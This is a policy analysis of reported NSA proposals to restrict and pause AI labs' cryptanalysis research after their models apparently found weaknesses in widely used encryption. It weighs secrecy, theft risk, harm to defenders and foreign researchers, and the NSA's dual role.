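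Security clearances could have the greatest effect on secrecy. A clearance alone would not require researchers to keep their company's discoveries secret, but the New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted to confine the research to a small team working closely with the agency. Officials might then argue that the government had helped produce the team's findings and could classify them.

A first look would give the NSA time to ask for a discovery to be kept secret, and perhaps to use it before anyone repaired the code, but it would not by itself stop publication. The companies have already moved towards the third proposal by adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used codes.

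Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. It noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The proposals, if imposed, would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s.

### The fear of theft

The reported reason for the pause fits the aim of holding back a rival. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break codes. He adds that the companies are responsible for their own security. The NSA did not confirm that this was its reason, but it said in a statement that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

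A pause limits how much more there is to steal, but it doesn't protect what the companies have already found. Better security would protect both existing and future findings, and the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models. A pause is therefore easiest to justify if it lasts only until that security is good enough, but none of the reports mentions an end date.

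### The dispute over government control

Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. A company cannot easily judge what a discovery would be worth to a foreign intelligence service, or whether that service already has it. The NSA can judge both much better. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

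But the government's interest in encryption does not by itself justify an informal arrangement. Congress could pass a law that limits the restrictions and lets researchers appeal. Altman also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the officials who examine OpenAI's models.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity researcher, doubts that the restrictions could work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, as Wheatley reports. Other experts warned that the rules would give foreign companies doing the same research an advantage. The history of public-key cryptography supports Soghoian, since British government mathematicians kept their invention secret and American academics reinvented it within a few years.

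However, the government may need only enough time for people to change their codes, not a monopoly. Suppose China would have a practical attack today without secrecy, but in eight months with it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so an attack in eight months would come too late to work on them. An organisation that needed three years to move would be exposed for 28 months instead of 36.

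Delay does less to protect messages already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. If China has stored a diplomatic cable, keeping research secret only postpones the day China can read it. The delay has some value if the cable's contents soon go out of date, but very little if they name an agent who will still be working in ten years.

### Whether the curbs would harm defenders

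People test a code by trying to break it, so a ban on attacks also bans testing. The joint statement says that a code becomes trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. It cites an article by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. She argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a pause could leave American defenders less informed than their attackers.

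Castro similarly argues that limits on researchers could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that large technology companies and independent experts also said controls would hurt national security. Many of these companies have an interest in opposing the rules because they would have to obey them.

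An official could answer that defenders do not need to know how an attack works. The replacement codes already exist, and people can install them without seeing the mathematics used to break the old ones. The proposed rules would also let cleared researchers continue testing.

This answer works well for the old codes but less well for their replacements. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks to improve, and that being able to switch codes quickly now matters more than faith in any one code. Outside cryptographers concluded that Anthropic's lattice papers, which deal with the mathematics behind the new standards, did not threaten codes in use. A small team with security clearances could do some of this checking, but it would be a poor substitute for thousands of independent researchers.

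University researchers could lose the most. According to Democracy Now!, the restrictions would cut them off from AI tools for encryption research and leave the work to people the NSA had approved. A company's safeguards also might not reliably distinguish a professor testing a new code from a criminal attacking an old one, since both would make similar requests of the model.

Secrecy about which codes are weak also has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, told organisations to hurry without naming any code. He fears that a rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and bring down important systems. Wheatley reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value after the warnings.

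### Foreign staff

The AI companies employ researchers from around the world, and the United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens. Experts told Reuters that requiring clearances would probably stop foreign employees from continuing their research, even on work they had written.

The damage would be much smaller if the rule covered only a few dozen specialists, as the reported plan for a small team suggests. Supporters could also share the Harrises' worry about Chinese pressure on employees. But taking foreign researchers off a project would not erase their knowledge of weaknesses they had already discovered, and it might encourage them to accept jobs abroad.

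### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

The NSA protects American communications and also reads foreign ones. A weakness in a widely used code puts American communications at risk but can help the agency read foreign ones. Soghoian told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

Castro cites a case in which the NSA secretly weakened encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the agency had influenced a NIST standard for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator used to make encryption keys. NIST later withdrew the generator. The affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards.

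Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the companies found. If it did, and kept quiet to exploit them, it wasted years in which people could have changed their codes in an orderly way. He offers no evidence that it knew, and only people with access to classified information could say. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian considers it tilted towards secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of codes.

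The best argument in the NSA's defence is that in December it urged the owners of important systems to replace weak codes, which it would hardly have done if it wanted foreigners to go on using them. According to VandeHei, the companies' findings led the agency to issue this warning sooner than even the companies expected. But officials had known about the research for months by then, and they still did not name the weak codes. The warning suggests that protection was part of the agency's purpose, though it could also have used the findings for spying in the meantime.

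### How the five claims fare

**The state can reach the information.** This condition held unusually well because the companies reported their discoveries voluntarily. It might not hold next time if companies lose control of their research by reporting a discovery. They might test their models less thoroughly or tell officials later. The NSA's influence also stops at the border, and the joint statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs".

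The order has kept the companies from publishing their methods, and no public leak had appeared by December 8. What they had achieved was much harder to keep secret. Soghoian describes how outsiders pieced it together within two days of the warning. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the codes flagged in the NSA's guidance that somebody might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves was broken, in the cryptographers' sense.

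If these clues are right, rival researchers now know that such an attack exists and roughly where to look. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave competitors a similar hint about reasoning models. The government could hardly have avoided this, since it couldn't tell people which codes to replace without also showing attackers which ones may be weak.

**The rival cannot get it another way.** Anthropic's and OpenAI's discoveries show that leading AI models can find flaws of this kind, but they are only moderate evidence that a Chinese company could soon find these particular ones. The two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. But both are American, have similar access to advanced chips and were testing models ahead of anything on sale. The joint statement also does not say that they found the same weakness.

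In 2026, publicly released Chinese models were about four to eight months behind American ones, and American companies' unreleased models were perhaps two months further ahead. If the American companies had the necessary models in July, Chinese models of similar ability would arrive roughly between January and May 2027. General test scores may be a poor guide to this kind of mathematics, and the attack may need more computing power than Chinese companies can spare. Still, on this estimate, slower organisations would have little time to change their codes.

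The claim that the rival's forces need the research is stronger for code-breaking than for almost any other AI research. An intelligence service that has stored foreign messages needs only the method and enough computing power to read them, without having to build a weapon or retrain an army. But the method would be worth much less to China if its own code-breakers had already found it, and outsiders cannot know whether they have.

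Nobody has measured whether the curbs hurt the United States less than its rivals. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated, and that the pause might help Chinese companies catch up. That fear may be exaggerated, because a pause confined to code-breaking should not slow the rest of a company's AI research much. The greater risk is to security at home, because American businesses and agencies depend on the codes the researchers were testing and would suffer if a foreign intelligence service found a weakness first.

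### Why most AI research is different

Code-breaking has several features that make secrecy more useful than it would be for, say, a new way to train AI models.

| | Code-breaking method | General training method |
|---|---|---|
| What else a rival needs | Intercepted messages and computing power | Data, chips, engineers and a use for the model |
| Traces in a product | None, if the company never sells the method | Often some, in the model's answers |
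| Commercial value to the company | Low | High |
| When secrecy can end | When people have changed their codes | No obvious date |
| Government expertise | The NSA has studied codes for decades | Companies usually know more than officials |

A company can keep a code-breaking method on a few isolated computers without losing sales. But it would give up most of the benefit of a better training method if it hid that method in the same way and never sold a model trained with it.

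Keeping a secret for a year, while people install a known replacement, is much easier than keeping it indefinitely. The end date also limits the harm to research, provided that officials lift the restriction when the danger has passed.

The companies' cooperation may not carry over to other fields either. They had little to gain from publishing an attack on internet security, and they would have faced terrible publicity if a criminal had used it. But their revenue depends on improving their models' general abilities. If the NSA asked them to stop that work, they would have a strong reason to demand a legal order and then challenge it in court.
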